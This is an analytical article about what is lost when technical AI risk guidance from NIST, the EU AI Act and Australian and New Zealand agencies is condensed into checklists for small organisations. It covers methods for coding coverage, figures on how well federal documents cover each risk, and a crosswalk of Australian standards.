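# What gets lost when AI safety guidance is simplified for organisations without specialists

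## How technical risk guidance becomes a checklist

Simplified AI risk guidance is advice on using artificial intelligence (AI) safely, written for organisations with no specialist on staff. Governments, standards bodies and companies publish it as checklists, questionnaires and short guides. These are usually based on much longer technical documents, written for readers who can test software and weigh one risk against another. A short version has little room for that testing and weighing, so its author must either leave it out or do it for the reader.

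In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a volume of more than fifty pages on the risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It includes controls, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. For example, item MS-2.5-003 is an instruction to check the sources and citations in a system's output, both in testing before deployment and in monitoring afterwards. NIST lists this control with the risk it addresses and the result the organisation should reach. The risk is confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a system presents with confidence, and the result is a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable. NIST intends this work for subject experts and testers.

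The Australian Cyber Security Centre produced the eleven-page *Artificial intelligence for small business* jointly with New Zealand, where NCSC-NZ's announcement, *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026), is dated 14 January 2026. One of several bullet points in the guide is to train and remind staff to verify what the AI system produces. Three pages later, in a nine-item checklist, this advice becomes "I know where and how to fact-check the AI system's outputs". The four-item *Checklist for AI security* on Own Your Online, New Zealand's security site for small businesses, has the same line with "tool" in place of "system".

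The agencies do not present their guide as a digest of NIST's volume, so the same control appears in ever shorter documents that may not be successive edits of one text. In NIST's version, testers examine a particular system more than once. The tick-box only records what the owner knows, so an owner who has never checked a single output can tick it honestly. The joint guide includes the case of a lawyer who presumably knew where to look up a case, but who filed AI-invented precedents with a court in 2025 and lost the right to run a law practice.

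Shortening a list can also improve an item. On the nine-item list, the owner "knows the process" for handling a security incident. On the four-item list, the owner has a response plan in place, and the item links to a template for writing one.

### Deployers, hazards and risks

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, whether or not it built the system. A non-expert deployer has no staff who specialise in AI, security or risk management, such as a plumber with an automated booking assistant, a primary school, a village charity or a small council. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), fewer than 20% of U.S. firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250. The Bureau asked about the previous two weeks, so the figures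 may miss occasional users. They may also miss employees who use a chatbot without telling the owner.

Four terms recur in guidance of this kind: hazard, risk, control and residual risk. Suppose a housing charity has an AI assistant draft replies to people who ask about benefit deadlines. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is that the assistant sometimes invents a date. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Here, that means how often a wrong date reaches a client and how much a missed payment costs them. The charity's control is a rule that a worker checks every date against the government's website before sending the reply. Residual risk is the risk that remains with that control in place. For example, if the assistant drafts 200 replies a month and gets four dates wrong, and the worker catches three, one client a month still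 receives a false deadline.

Whether one a month is acceptable is a judgement that depends on who the clients are and what else the charity could do with the worker's time. NIST's profile includes this judgement as an explicit test that the residual risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. Neither checklist has an item about it.

### The long documents and their short versions

Most simplified guidance is based on four longer documents, called source guidance here. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and open to organisations of every size. It has four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (finding out what could go wrong in a given setting), measure and manage. The trade site Tech Jack Solutions counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories below these. The framework's generative AI profile, which applies it to one technology, contains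 the citation check. The profile covers 12 risks and has about 35 pages of suggested actions.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents in small companies, summarises ISO/IEC 42001 as an international standard with requirements for setting up and maintaining an AI management system. Such a system is a set of policies, roles and reviews, not software.

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to provide human oversight and follow the provider's instructions, among other duties. Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and firms that provide public services, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing many of the high-risk rules came into force on 27 July 2026. For the systems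 in the Act's Annex III, which include those for employment, education and credit assessment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Agent Liability EU, a reference site that mapped the proposal before its adoption, had listed both articles among the duties the proposal would defer.

One kind of short version, the quick-start guide, keeps the structure of its source and cuts the contents. The clearest model is NIST's small-business guide to the Cybersecurity Framework (2024), which puts the framework's own code beside each suggested action, so a reader who wants more on multi-factor authentication can follow PR.AA-03 back to the full text. NIST's *Introducing the RMF Small Enterprise Quick Start Guide* (2024) describes a similar product for another security framework, with an overview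 of seven steps, basic tasks for each, sample planning tables and questions to consider. NIST's list of small-business guides (2024) had four entries in November 2025, none of them for the AI framework. U.S. Congress' *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* would require NIST to develop AI resources for small businesses, and IEDC's *U.S. House Passes Small Business AI Advancement Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in February 2026.

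An organisation filling in a questionnaire, such as the British government's draft self-assessment for AI management, answers questions about its own practices and may receive a score. A screening tool takes a description of the intended use and returns likely risks. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on automated compliance checks, gives the example of Usage Governance Advisor, which derives a risk assessment and safeguards from what the user says the system is for. A third form is the one-page checklist, and some of these come with a statement of their limits. The New Zealand Institute of Directors' *AI Usage Policy Checklist* (2026), for example, is presented as consistent with ISO/IEC 42001 but "not a full AI management system".

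### From source to tick-box, step by step

Writing a short version starts with choosing which risks to include. NIST's profile lists twelve, including confabulation, data privacy and easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. The Australian and New Zealand guide lists three: data leaks, unreliable or manipulated output, and weaknesses at suppliers. Most of the difference makes sense, because the guide covers only cyber security and a small business such as a florist doesn't need controls against weapons design. But the guide also omits intellectual property, and a florist who uses an AI system to draw a logo does face a copyright question. Controls can be lost in the same way. Own Your Online's *Help manage security risks when using AI*, the web page behind the four-item list, repeats much of the joint guide almost word for word but omits the bullet about keeping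 a human involved in high-stakes decisions. Australia's government had to make similar choices for all AI risks when it condensed its national guidance in 2025.

The next step, simplifying the wording, shortens definitions and removes conditions and expressions of doubt. NIST's account of confabulation includes invented logic and citations used to support a false answer. The joint guide defines a hallucination as a response that "sounds correct but isn't true". Someone who has only the joint guide's definition might test a doubtful answer by asking the system to explain it, and take a fluent explanation as confirmation.

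The writer then turns judgements into questions. This works well when the answer is a fact. For example, NIST's small-business security guide has a table of accounts (bank, email, tax and so on) with a yes-or-no column for multi-factor authentication. The nine-item checklist uses the same form for "I have verified that the AI vendor is committed to security", but two careful owners could answer differently about the same vendor, depending on what they count as commitment. The checklist helps a little by giving recognised security standards as examples.

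Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation maps the risks of its own setting before it picks controls. The author of a checklist does this analysis once, for an imagined typical business, and passes on only the result. Food regulators similarly excused small kitchens from parts of HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), the standard method for finding and controlling hazards in food production. The resulting list may not fit an organisation that uses AI in an unusual way. For example, a school that runs pupils' essays through an AI system to look for signs of distress may find nothing about that use on the checklist, and no method for working out the risks itself.

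Much of what remains relies on the vendor. A small firm cannot inspect a model, so the joint guide refers it to the vendor's terms, privacy policy and incident process, and four of the nine checklist items depend largely on what the vendor discloses or promises. The vendor wants to make the sale, and its information doesn't cover how the deployer uses the product. In the charity's case, that use would cause the harm.

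Once the guidance has been simplified, it still has to change what people do. Even a control kept word for word may have no effect if, for example, the owner ticks the box in March and in June hires two people who never see the checklist.

Finally, a checklist can go out of date when its source changes. NIST is revising its AI framework, and the White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST will update the framework's Playbook, a collection of suggested actions, only after that revision, so a short guide based on the Playbook would have to wait for both. In Europe, a checklist written in spring 2026 that gave August as the deadline for high-risk duties was out of date before August because the AI Act was amended. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists AI literacy, the duty to see that staff understand the systems they use, among the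 other subjects the amendment changed. Brevity can help here, since a single web page is easy to amend. Own Your Online's page has a warning about AI that quickly finds exploitable software flaws, which the longer joint guide lacks.

### Whether the trade is worth making

People disagree about how to view what is lost when guidance becomes a checklist. Some argue that omissions are dangerous because the reader cannot see them. A business owner who has ticked every item cannot tell which risks the list left out, and may stop looking. The *PASTA* paper similarly criticises risk-prediction tools for focusing on the harms of a particular use and typically overlooking data governance, accountability and legal requirements. NIST's own cautions fit this view. Its *Playbook FAQ* describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor an ordered list of steps", and its small-business guides carry a notice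 that they do not replace the originals.

*Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (2025) argues for simplified governance in small firms, starting with basic checklists, data templates and staff training, and adding formal risk management as use grows. If a firm wouldn't read a long guide, a short one should be compared with no guidance at all. A short guide can also remove more risk overall if more firms follow it. For example, if every firm starts with the same risk, a full guide that removes 80% of the risk in the 5% of firms that follow it removes 4% overall, while a short one that removes 30% in 40% of firms removes 12%. These figures are made up, and nobody has good ones.

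Some evidence suggests that few businesses manage the security risks of AI or know of official security guidance. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British study, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that only 24% of that group had cyber security practices in place for its risks. When interviewers named the government's "10 Steps" security guidance, 17% of businesses had heard of it. The same share had heard of Cyber Essentials, a scheme that reduces security to five areas of technical control, so shortening guidance does not by itself get it noticed.

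The effect of a short guide depends on what the organisation would have done without it. A four-person firm would often have done nothing, so even a thin checklist is likely to help. But 27% of businesses in the British survey named outside security or IT consultants as a source of advice, and a firm that drops its consultant because it has completed the checklist has probably made itself less safe. The long document is also incomplete, and not everything cut from it is a loss. NIST left speculative risks out of its generative AI profile, and the profile's suggested actions mainly reflect the four topics its working group took up, including the provenance of digital content. A plumbing firm loses little if a short guide omits the pages on watermarks and cryptographic signatures.

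Very little research tests any of this directly on AI guidance. For *TESSA* (2026), researchers at Tampere University in Finland built a customised version of ChatGPT to advise small firms on the AI Act and compared it with the standard version on 100 questions. Expert reviewers judged the guidance from both to be generally strong, but this does not show whether any firm acted on it or came to less harm. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found that researchers evaluating such tools mostly study usability. Only four publications directly discussed claims that a tool was effective, and the evidence in two of those came from a classroom and a series of pilot workshops. Evidence about what people do with simplified rules comes mainly from food safety and computer security, which researchers have studied for longer. Applying it to AI is an inference, because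 few controls on a chatbot can be checked as consistently as the reading on a fridge thermometer.

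## How to measure what a shorter document loses

Counting headings is the quickest way to compare a long document with a short one, but it misleads because one heading can cover several risks. By that count, the Australian and New Zealand guide keeps three of the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile. But one of those three, unreliable or manipulated output, could cover anything from an invented fact to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads, which make it act against its user's or operator's wishes). Researchers avoid this problem by coding both documents against a separate, fixed list of risks.

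### Coding two documents against one list

The coder starts with a written definition of each risk and decides, before reading either document, what will count as a mention. The coder then reads the long document, gives every risk on the list a score, notes the passage that justifies it, and does the same for the short one. On a simple scale, a risk scores 1 if the document never mentions it, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 if the document sets out clear measures. These scores give three figures:

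- Breadth = risks scoring 2 or 3 ÷ all risks on the list
- Depth = risks scoring 3 ÷ risks scoring 2 or 3
- Share retained = risks scoring 2 or 3 in both documents ÷ risks scoring 2 or 3 in the long one

Suppose a long guide mentions 12 of 24 risks and gives measures for eight of them. Its short version mentions five risks, one of them new, and gives measures for three. Breadth, the share of the 24 risks mentioned, falls from 50% to 21%. The short version retains four of the original 12 risks, or 33%. Dividing five by 12 would give 42%, because it would count the new risk as retained. Short versions do sometimes add risks, as Own Your Online's page does with its warning about software flaws discovered by AI.

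Depth is easier to misread because it can fall only slightly even when most risks have lost their measures. In this example it falls from 67% to 60%, but if the new risk is one of the three with measures, the shorter document keeps measures for only two of the original eight. An author can even raise depth by deleting every risk that the long guide treated thinly. It is safer to look for the same eight risks in the shorter document and report that two of the eight still have measures there.

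Controls can be counted the same way. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 controls from 13 frameworks and sorts all but 16 of them into 23 types, such as incident response and data governance. NIST's generative AI profile alone supplied 203. A nine-item checklist can't include all 203, but it could include one control from each of nine types, and a count by type would show which kinds had been lost.

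A second person should then code the documents, or a sample of them, without seeing the first person's scores. The way they measure agreement matters, because most risks are absent from a short guide and two coders will agree about absences almost automatically. Suppose each coder finds three of 24 risks in a checklist, and only one risk is on both lists. They agree on 20 of the 24, or 83%. The Jaccard index, which divides the risks both coders found by the risks either found, is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

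Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each picked three risks at random would agree on 78% of the list, so kappa here is only about 0.24. The coders would need to tighten their definitions and start again.

### The MIT list of 24 risks

Most of the recent figures use a list of risks from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 777 risks from 43 published classifications and, to fit them, adapted an existing scheme into one with seven domains and 23 categories. The average document covered seven of the 23 categories, and the broadest covered 16.

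Those 2024 figures are out of date. The repository now contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and has a 24th category for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and collude, come into conflict or pass failures on to one another. The average framework covers eight of the 24 categories, and the range is one to 20. So even at full length, frameworks written by specialists leave out two thirds of the categories on average.

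Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have two people independently extract and code the risks, and that they have not formally tested whether outsiders can reliably sort new risks into the categories. They also left out likelihood and severity, so any measure of breadth based on their categories gives AI welfare the same weight as data leaks.

### A language model as the coder

Two people can code a pair of guides in an afternoon, but not a thousand laws. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted the initiative's governance mapping with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which maintains AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to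 classify more than 950 documents. An update in April 2026 raised the total to more than 1,000.

The model applies the three-point scale described above, with some extra rules. A score of 3 requires comprehensive measures with clear procedures, which typically take up at least a paragraph. Another rule covers governance failure, the risk that rules and oversight can't keep up with AI. When scoring this risk, the model should ignore descriptions of how an agency is organised unless the document explains how those arrangements might fail.

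The paragraph rule works for statutes but underrates checklists. Own Your Online's item on incident response links to a template and is more useful to a shop owner than many paragraphs, but a coder applying the rule strictly would give it a 2. Anyone using this scale for short guides should replace the length test with a test of whether the reader can tell what to do.

The trial covered only six documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text merely contains governance language. According to a newsletter's summary of the April update to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, broad phrases such as "risk management" lead the model to find governance failure where there is none. The summary also reports that the team cut an earlier five-point scale to three points to improve reliability and rewrote the prompts to make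 the model less overconfident. The Initiative is still carrying out a systematic validation and relies on spot checks in the meantime.

Models and people have agreed to varying degrees on similar coding tasks. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company annual reports, compared a model's labels with one person's on 474 passages. The average Jaccard index was 0.73 for the type of AI mention but only 0.33 for the kind of risk, mostly because the model assigned more labels. Many of the extra labels were valid, and with only one human coder, the study could not measure how much two people would have disagreed. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classified responses to AI incidents, used two people. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. A gap between a model and one person is therefore weak evidence that the model is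 wrong.

Models do worse when they have to find the items as well as label them. Saeri and colleagues tried using models to extract controls for their list of 831, but found that the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted controls, so people did the work. A comparison of two guides is meant to detect omissions, so a person should read the short guide in full, which won't take long.

### What 684 federal documents cover

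*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 16 September 2026) is the fullest application of the method so far. It covers 684 US federal documents from AGORA, enacted or proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a given risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that score 3. For example, 332 of the 684 documents mention AI system security, a breadth of 49%, and 73 of those 332 treat it well enough to score 3, a depth of 22%.

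| Domain | Risk category | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| | Toxic content | 38 | 6% | 45% |
| | Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 38% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| | AI system security | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 91 | 13% | 27% |
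| | Loss of a shared picture of reality | 41 | 6% | 29% |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19% | 38% |
| | Cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams (two categories) | 160 and 112 | 23% and 16% | 39% and 43% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12% | 29% |
| | Loss of human agency | 64 | 9% | 25% |
| Socio-economic and environmental | Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 5% |
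| | Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| | Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0% |
| | Competitive dynamics (racing at the expense of safety) | 251 | 37% | 16% |
| | Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 40% |
| | Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 5% |
| AI system safety and failures | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| | Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 27% |
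| | Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 44% |
| | AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | none |
| | Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 11% |

Cyberattacks and fraud share a row because Hung and colleagues swap the definitions of the two risks, so it is unclear which count belongs to which.

No category reaches a depth of 50%. Governance failure is the only one that combines high breadth with a depth above 40%, but the model reportedly over-detects it, so its true figures may be lower. This bias makes the low counts more believable, since a model that over-detects coverage is unlikely to have missed hundreds of mentions of multi-agent risks. The lowest depth figures are less reliable, however. The 11% for multi-agent risks, for example, comes from one document out of nine.

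Hung and colleagues used a survey of 272 experts as their yardstick. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran the survey in late 2025 and reported it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Among other things, the experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, on a scale of 1 to 5.

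Hung and colleagues convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

Gap = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − sector's share of documents

A sector rated 5 that appears in 30% of the documents on a risk has a gap of 0.7. A sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared gaps, which gives large gaps extra influence. A second version includes depth, so that a sector with many mentions but few measures also does badly.

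Finance and health care had the largest gaps on the second version. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet for every risk domain, fewer than 30% of the documents mention it. The health care category also includes social assistance, so it would cover many charities. Of the 220 documents that mention education, 24% describe measures for it in any detail. Only 33 documents mention accommodation, food and similar services, and two of those do so in detail, so someone writing a guide for cafés has very little federal AI text to shorten.

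These gaps are useful mainly for ranking sectors. Almost every sector has a positive gap, because the experts rated most sectors medium or high and no topic comes close to appearing in every document. AGORA also excludes general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and finance and health care have many such laws.

### Losses that a short guide inherits

A risk can be missing from a checklist because its author cut it or because the source never had it. In the invented example above, the short guide lacks 19 of the 24 risks, but its author cut only eight of them. The other 11 were already missing from the long guide, so attributing all 19 to shortening would make the loss look more than twice as large as it was.

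The federal figures suggest that checklists often inherit gaps from their source documents. If 99% of documents don't mention multi-agent risks and 94% don't mention environmental harm, a checklist that omits these risks may only be reflecting its source. The same applies to power centralisation, job quality and the devaluation of human effort. A longer checklist would not help much, because its author would have few, if any, official measures to copy.

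This inference is safest for multi-agent risks, which rarely appear in the documents researchers have examined. Slattery and colleagues found them in only 7% of the 74 frameworks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) coded the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies against the 24 categories, with a person checking every classification, and found that 1% of the top 100 acknowledged multi-agent risks.

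Whether simplification removed socio-economic and environmental risks depends on what the source document covered. More than 75% of the 74 frameworks cover at least part of that domain. Among the top 100 companies, 16% acknowledged environmental harm and 25% the devaluation of human creativity, but none acknowledged power centralisation. NIST's generative AI profile includes environmental impacts, so if a checklist drawn from it omits them, they were cut during simplification. The profile has no category for multi-agent risks, so their absence from the same checklist would be inherited from the profile.

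These figures don't represent AI rules worldwide, because the corpus is American and federal, and even the wider AGORA collection is mostly American and federal too. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) provides a partial check. It scores 21 instruments, including European ones, against 29 risks on a scale from 0 to 3. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. These results agree with the federal pattern, although they rely on one person's coding.

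Laws and guides also differ in what they can be expected to cover. Hung and colleagues count every document equally, and one of their examples is a section of a flood-forecasting act about a research fellowship. Nobody would expect that section to discuss job losses. If a risk has low breadth across such a collection, official text on it is probably scarce, but the only way to tell whether a particular checklist inherited its gap is to code the checklist's source.

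Experts can be worried about a risk even when it gets little coverage. In the Delphi survey, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate was 12% for environmental harm, 11% for power centralisation, and 11% for inequality and unemployment. These are averages of personal beliefs, and the researchers say they should not be read as calibrated frequencies.

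A florist can do almost nothing about power centralisation. The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for nearly all the risks. They held users and the affected public at most moderately responsible, though they considered these two groups the most vulnerable. But in Saeri and colleagues' company study, the experts gave deployers an average responsibility of 4.7 on a five-point scale for multi-agent risks, the highest for any risk. A plumber whose booking assistant exchanges messages with a supplier's ordering agent already faces a small version of this risk, and neither the long documents nor the short ones are likely to help.

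### From coverage to protection

A document can cover a risk well without protecting anyone. Many of the 684 documents are proposals. Only 44% of the documents classed as binding law in the wider archive are in force, according to the newsletter summary of *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* gives 2% of the combinations of instrument and risk its top score, which is for measures with enforcement. Guidance for small firms usually has no enforcement, so its effect depends on the people who read it.

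A simple model makes that dependence explicit:

Protection = sum over all risks of (weight × covered × understood × carried out × effectiveness)

*Weight* is the expected yearly harm from a risk without controls, calculated as its probability multiplied by its severity. *Covered* is 1 if the guide has a control for the risk and 0 if it doesn't. *Understood* is the chance that someone in the organisation reads and understands the control, and *carried out* is the chance that they then act on it. *Effectiveness* is the share of the harm that the control prevents when people use it. The factors are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the guide provides no protection against that risk.

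The housing charity whose AI assistant drafts replies to clients can serve as an example, using invented numbers. It faces five risks with a total weight of 100 units of harm. A long guide covers all five. A worker has a 0.3 chance of understanding a given control and a 0.5 chance of acting on it, and the controls are 0.8 effective, so the guide removes 12% of each risk (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). A short guide covers only the two largest risks. Staff are much more likely to understand it (0.9) and a little more likely to act on it (0.6), but its generic controls are only 0.5 effective, so it removes 27% of each risk it covers.

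| Risk to the charity | Weight | Harm removed by long guide | Harm removed by short guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paste client data into a chatbot | 40 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| A client receives wrong advice | 30 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Prompt injection in an incoming email | 15 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Unfair ranking of applicants | 10 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Assistant files an emergency as routine | 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 12.0 | 18.9 |
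| Total if the emergency has a weight of 100 | 195 | 23.4 | 18.9 |

The short guide wins by 18.9 to 12.0, even though its breadth is two risks out of five and its controls are weaker.

The emergency has a weight of 5 because the charity assumed one chance in 1,000 each year of a harm worth 5,000 units. If the client who writes in is in immediate danger and the true harm is 100,000 units, the weight rises to 100 at the same probability. The long guide then removes 23.4 units and the short one still removes 18.9, so the ranking reverses. With these numbers, the two guides tie when the emergency has a weight of 62.5.

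In the second case, adding one line to the short guide can work better than using either guide as it stands. If the line tells staff to read every incoming message themselves, and the extra work lowers the chance of acting on each control from 0.6 to 0.5, the guide removes about 38 units. This assumes that the new control is as effective as the others and fits in one line, but controls for rare and severe risks often won't meet both conditions.

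The weights are the hardest part to fill in. The Delphi ratings can't be used directly because they concern harm to the whole world, and a charity needs to know about harm to its own clients. Tests of basic security controls provide some figures for effectiveness, but the charity would have to guess the chances that the guidance is understood and acted on. The model also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000 units as equal to a certain loss of 100. A charity that could not survive the larger loss, or could not forgive itself for it, should give the emergency more weight than its expected loss implies.

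The model also understates the harm omissions can do, because omissions are scored as zero. If the short guide leads the charity to drop a consultant who checked for prompt injection, the guide's value for that risk is negative.

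## Choosing which risks stay in

Short guides rarely list the risks and controls they leave out, but the Australian government's documents make these omissions unusually easy to trace. The government released a standard in 2024, replaced it in 2025 with a long version and a short one, and published a crosswalk, a table that matches each item in one document to its counterpart in another. Readers can use these texts to follow a control from the original standard towards the guide that a small charity is likely to read, and see where it was dropped.

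### One standard and two successors

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (September 2024) has ten "guardrails" on subjects such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping, with 116 numbered practices under them. The department focused on deployers because it had heard that they needed guidance most. Nine of the guardrails closely follow rules that the government was then considering making compulsory in high-risk settings, so adopting the standard also helped an organisation prepare for possible legislation.

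In October 2025 the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) replaced the ten guardrails with six "essential practices", in two versions. The long version, *Implementation practices*, has 74 numbered practices for governance professionals and technical experts. Eleven are for AI developers only, so 63 apply to a deployer. The short version, *Foundations*, is for small and medium-sized businesses, not-for-profits and others in the early stages of adopting AI. It has 30 items, with 13 under "Getting started" and 17 under "Next steps". The practices fill 29 pages in the old standard, 18 in the long version and six in the short one.

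The Centre had consulted industry through 2024 and 2025. Technical experts and companies with more experience of AI valued the old standard as a check on their own procedures. Most of the others wanted simpler, more practical guidance, particularly for smaller firms. The Centre also heard requests for more advice on buying AI systems and marking AI-generated content. It cited the Responsible AI Index, a survey that found smaller organisations struggling with the more demanding governance practices. The government had also promised to extend the standard to developers, so the Centre had to shorten the guidance for some readers while adding material for others. Publishing two versions was a reasonable way to do both.

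### Whether every old practice survived

The National AI Centre states that the long version incorporates all the practices in the old standard. At first sight, the crosswalk in its appendix confirms this, since it has a row for each of the 116 old practices.

But eight rows point only to practices that don't exist in the long version, such as 3.5.2 and 4.6.1. Two more refer to an introductory passage on documentation and record-keeping that the long version also lacks. Other rows lead to the wrong place. For example, the row for the old practice on setting a risk tolerance points to part b of a practice on staff training, and that practice has no part b.

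Many of these errors probably arose because the Centre compiled the table from an earlier draft and then renumbered the practices. For example, the crosswalk lists incident reporting as 3.5 where the text has 3.4, and information from suppliers as 4.5 where the text has 4.3. When the National AI Centre republished the document in 2026, it left the errors in and introduced new ones. The practices under heading 4.2 became 4.1.2 to 4.1.7, so another eleven rows no longer point to the right practices.

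All eight practices with dead references have a recognisable counterpart elsewhere in the long version, so a wrong number doesn't mean that a practice has gone. The losses are in the two rows that refer to the missing passage. One of the old practices covered version control and security for documents, and the other included auditable logs of how a system was monitored. The long version has no equivalent of either, so the claim that everything survived is not quite true.

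Even a correct row shows only that the new guidance still covers the subject, possibly in much less detail. The old standard had about 110 words on acceptance criteria, the conditions that a system must meet before an organisation starts using it. A deployer had to link each criterion to a particular harm, set a threshold at which that harm would count as adequately controlled, and record why the threshold was good enough. The matching practice in the long version is to define clear criteria that reflect the intended use, context and potential risks, and then to test. A specialist could work out the missing steps, but an organisation that has never written acceptance criteria would no longer have instructions for doing so.

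Responsibility for a control can also move from deployers to developers. The old standard required deployers testing a general-purpose system, such as one based on a large language model, to include adversarial testing such as red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The crosswalk matches this practice to one on ordinary testing before deployment. In the long version, red teaming appears only in a practice for developers of general-purpose AI. This is partly sensible, because a charity can't do much to probe a model it rents. But the developer can't test how the charity has connected that model to its inbox and client files.

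The crosswalk covers only numbered practices, and some of the material most useful to non-specialists was unnumbered. The old standard had 13 short notes headed "Key concept". One listed over-reliance, people's tendency to trust a system's output too much, as a key risk and warned that it could change as users became more familiar with the system. The long version never mentions over-reliance. Another note warned against letting the benefits of AI obscure its potential harms. The long version omits this warning too, and says that deployers assessing risks should also consider the consequences of not using the system.

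Nine of the ten guardrails also had a box of advice on dealing with suppliers. The revision removed the boxes, even though industry had asked for more help with buying AI systems. Some of the advice remains in numbered practices, including those on requesting a supplier's test results and putting the required information into contracts.

The four worked examples have gone as well. In one, a fictional retailer with 20 permanent staff considers using facial recognition to identify shoplifters. At 99% accuracy, the system could misidentify three of the shop's 300 daily visitors. The staff ask whether it is equally accurate for everyone and learn that accuracy falls to 95% for some racial groups. The supplier can't explain what it has done about this, and the retailer decides not to go ahead. A shop owner could put the same questions to a real salesperson, but neither of the new versions has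 a worked example like this one.

The revision also added controls. The long version has four numbered practices on retiring an AI system, while the old standard has none. These cover matters such as who makes the decision, what happens to the data and how the organisation will keep working. The long version also adds a plan for responding if a residual risk causes harm, and the reporting of near misses.

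### What the short version keeps, postpones and leaves out

No crosswalk connects the short version's items to those in the long version. Each of the short version's six sections ends with a link to the matching section of the long one, but the individual items have no references like those in NIST's small-business security guide. Readers can't rely on item numbers either, because item 5.3 covers monitoring in the short version and additional testing in the long one.

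The table below compares the three texts on some of the main subjects. "Kept" means a subject still has its own practice or item, and "merged" means it is now part of a broader one. In the short version, "postponed" means it appears only under "Next steps", and "absent" means it doesn't appear. The numbers are those of the 2024 and 2025 editions.

| Subject | 2024 standard | Long version | Short version |
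|---|---|---|---|
| Senior person responsible for AI | 1.1.1 | Kept (1.1.1) | Kept (1.1) |
| List of AI systems in use | 9.1.1 | Kept (4.1.1) | Kept (4.1) |
| Telling people about AI use | 6.1.2 | Merged (4.2.1) | Kept (4.2) |
| Ways to challenge a decision | 7.1.3 | Kept (2.2.1) | Kept (2.2) |
| Human oversight | 1.1.6 | Kept (6.1.1) | Kept (6.1) |
| Acceptance criteria | 4.2.1 | Merged (5.1.2) | Absent; general testing only (5.2) |
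| Unfair bias | 10.4.1 | Merged (2.1.5) | Merged (2.1) |
| Over-reliance | Note in 2.2 | Absent | Merged (2.1) |
| Supply-chain responsibility | 8.1.3 | Kept (1.2.1) | Postponed (1.5) |
| Training for accountable people | 1.3.1 | Kept (1.3.2) | Postponed (1.4) |
| Risk assessment for each use | 2.2.1 | Kept (3.2.2) | Postponed (3.3) |
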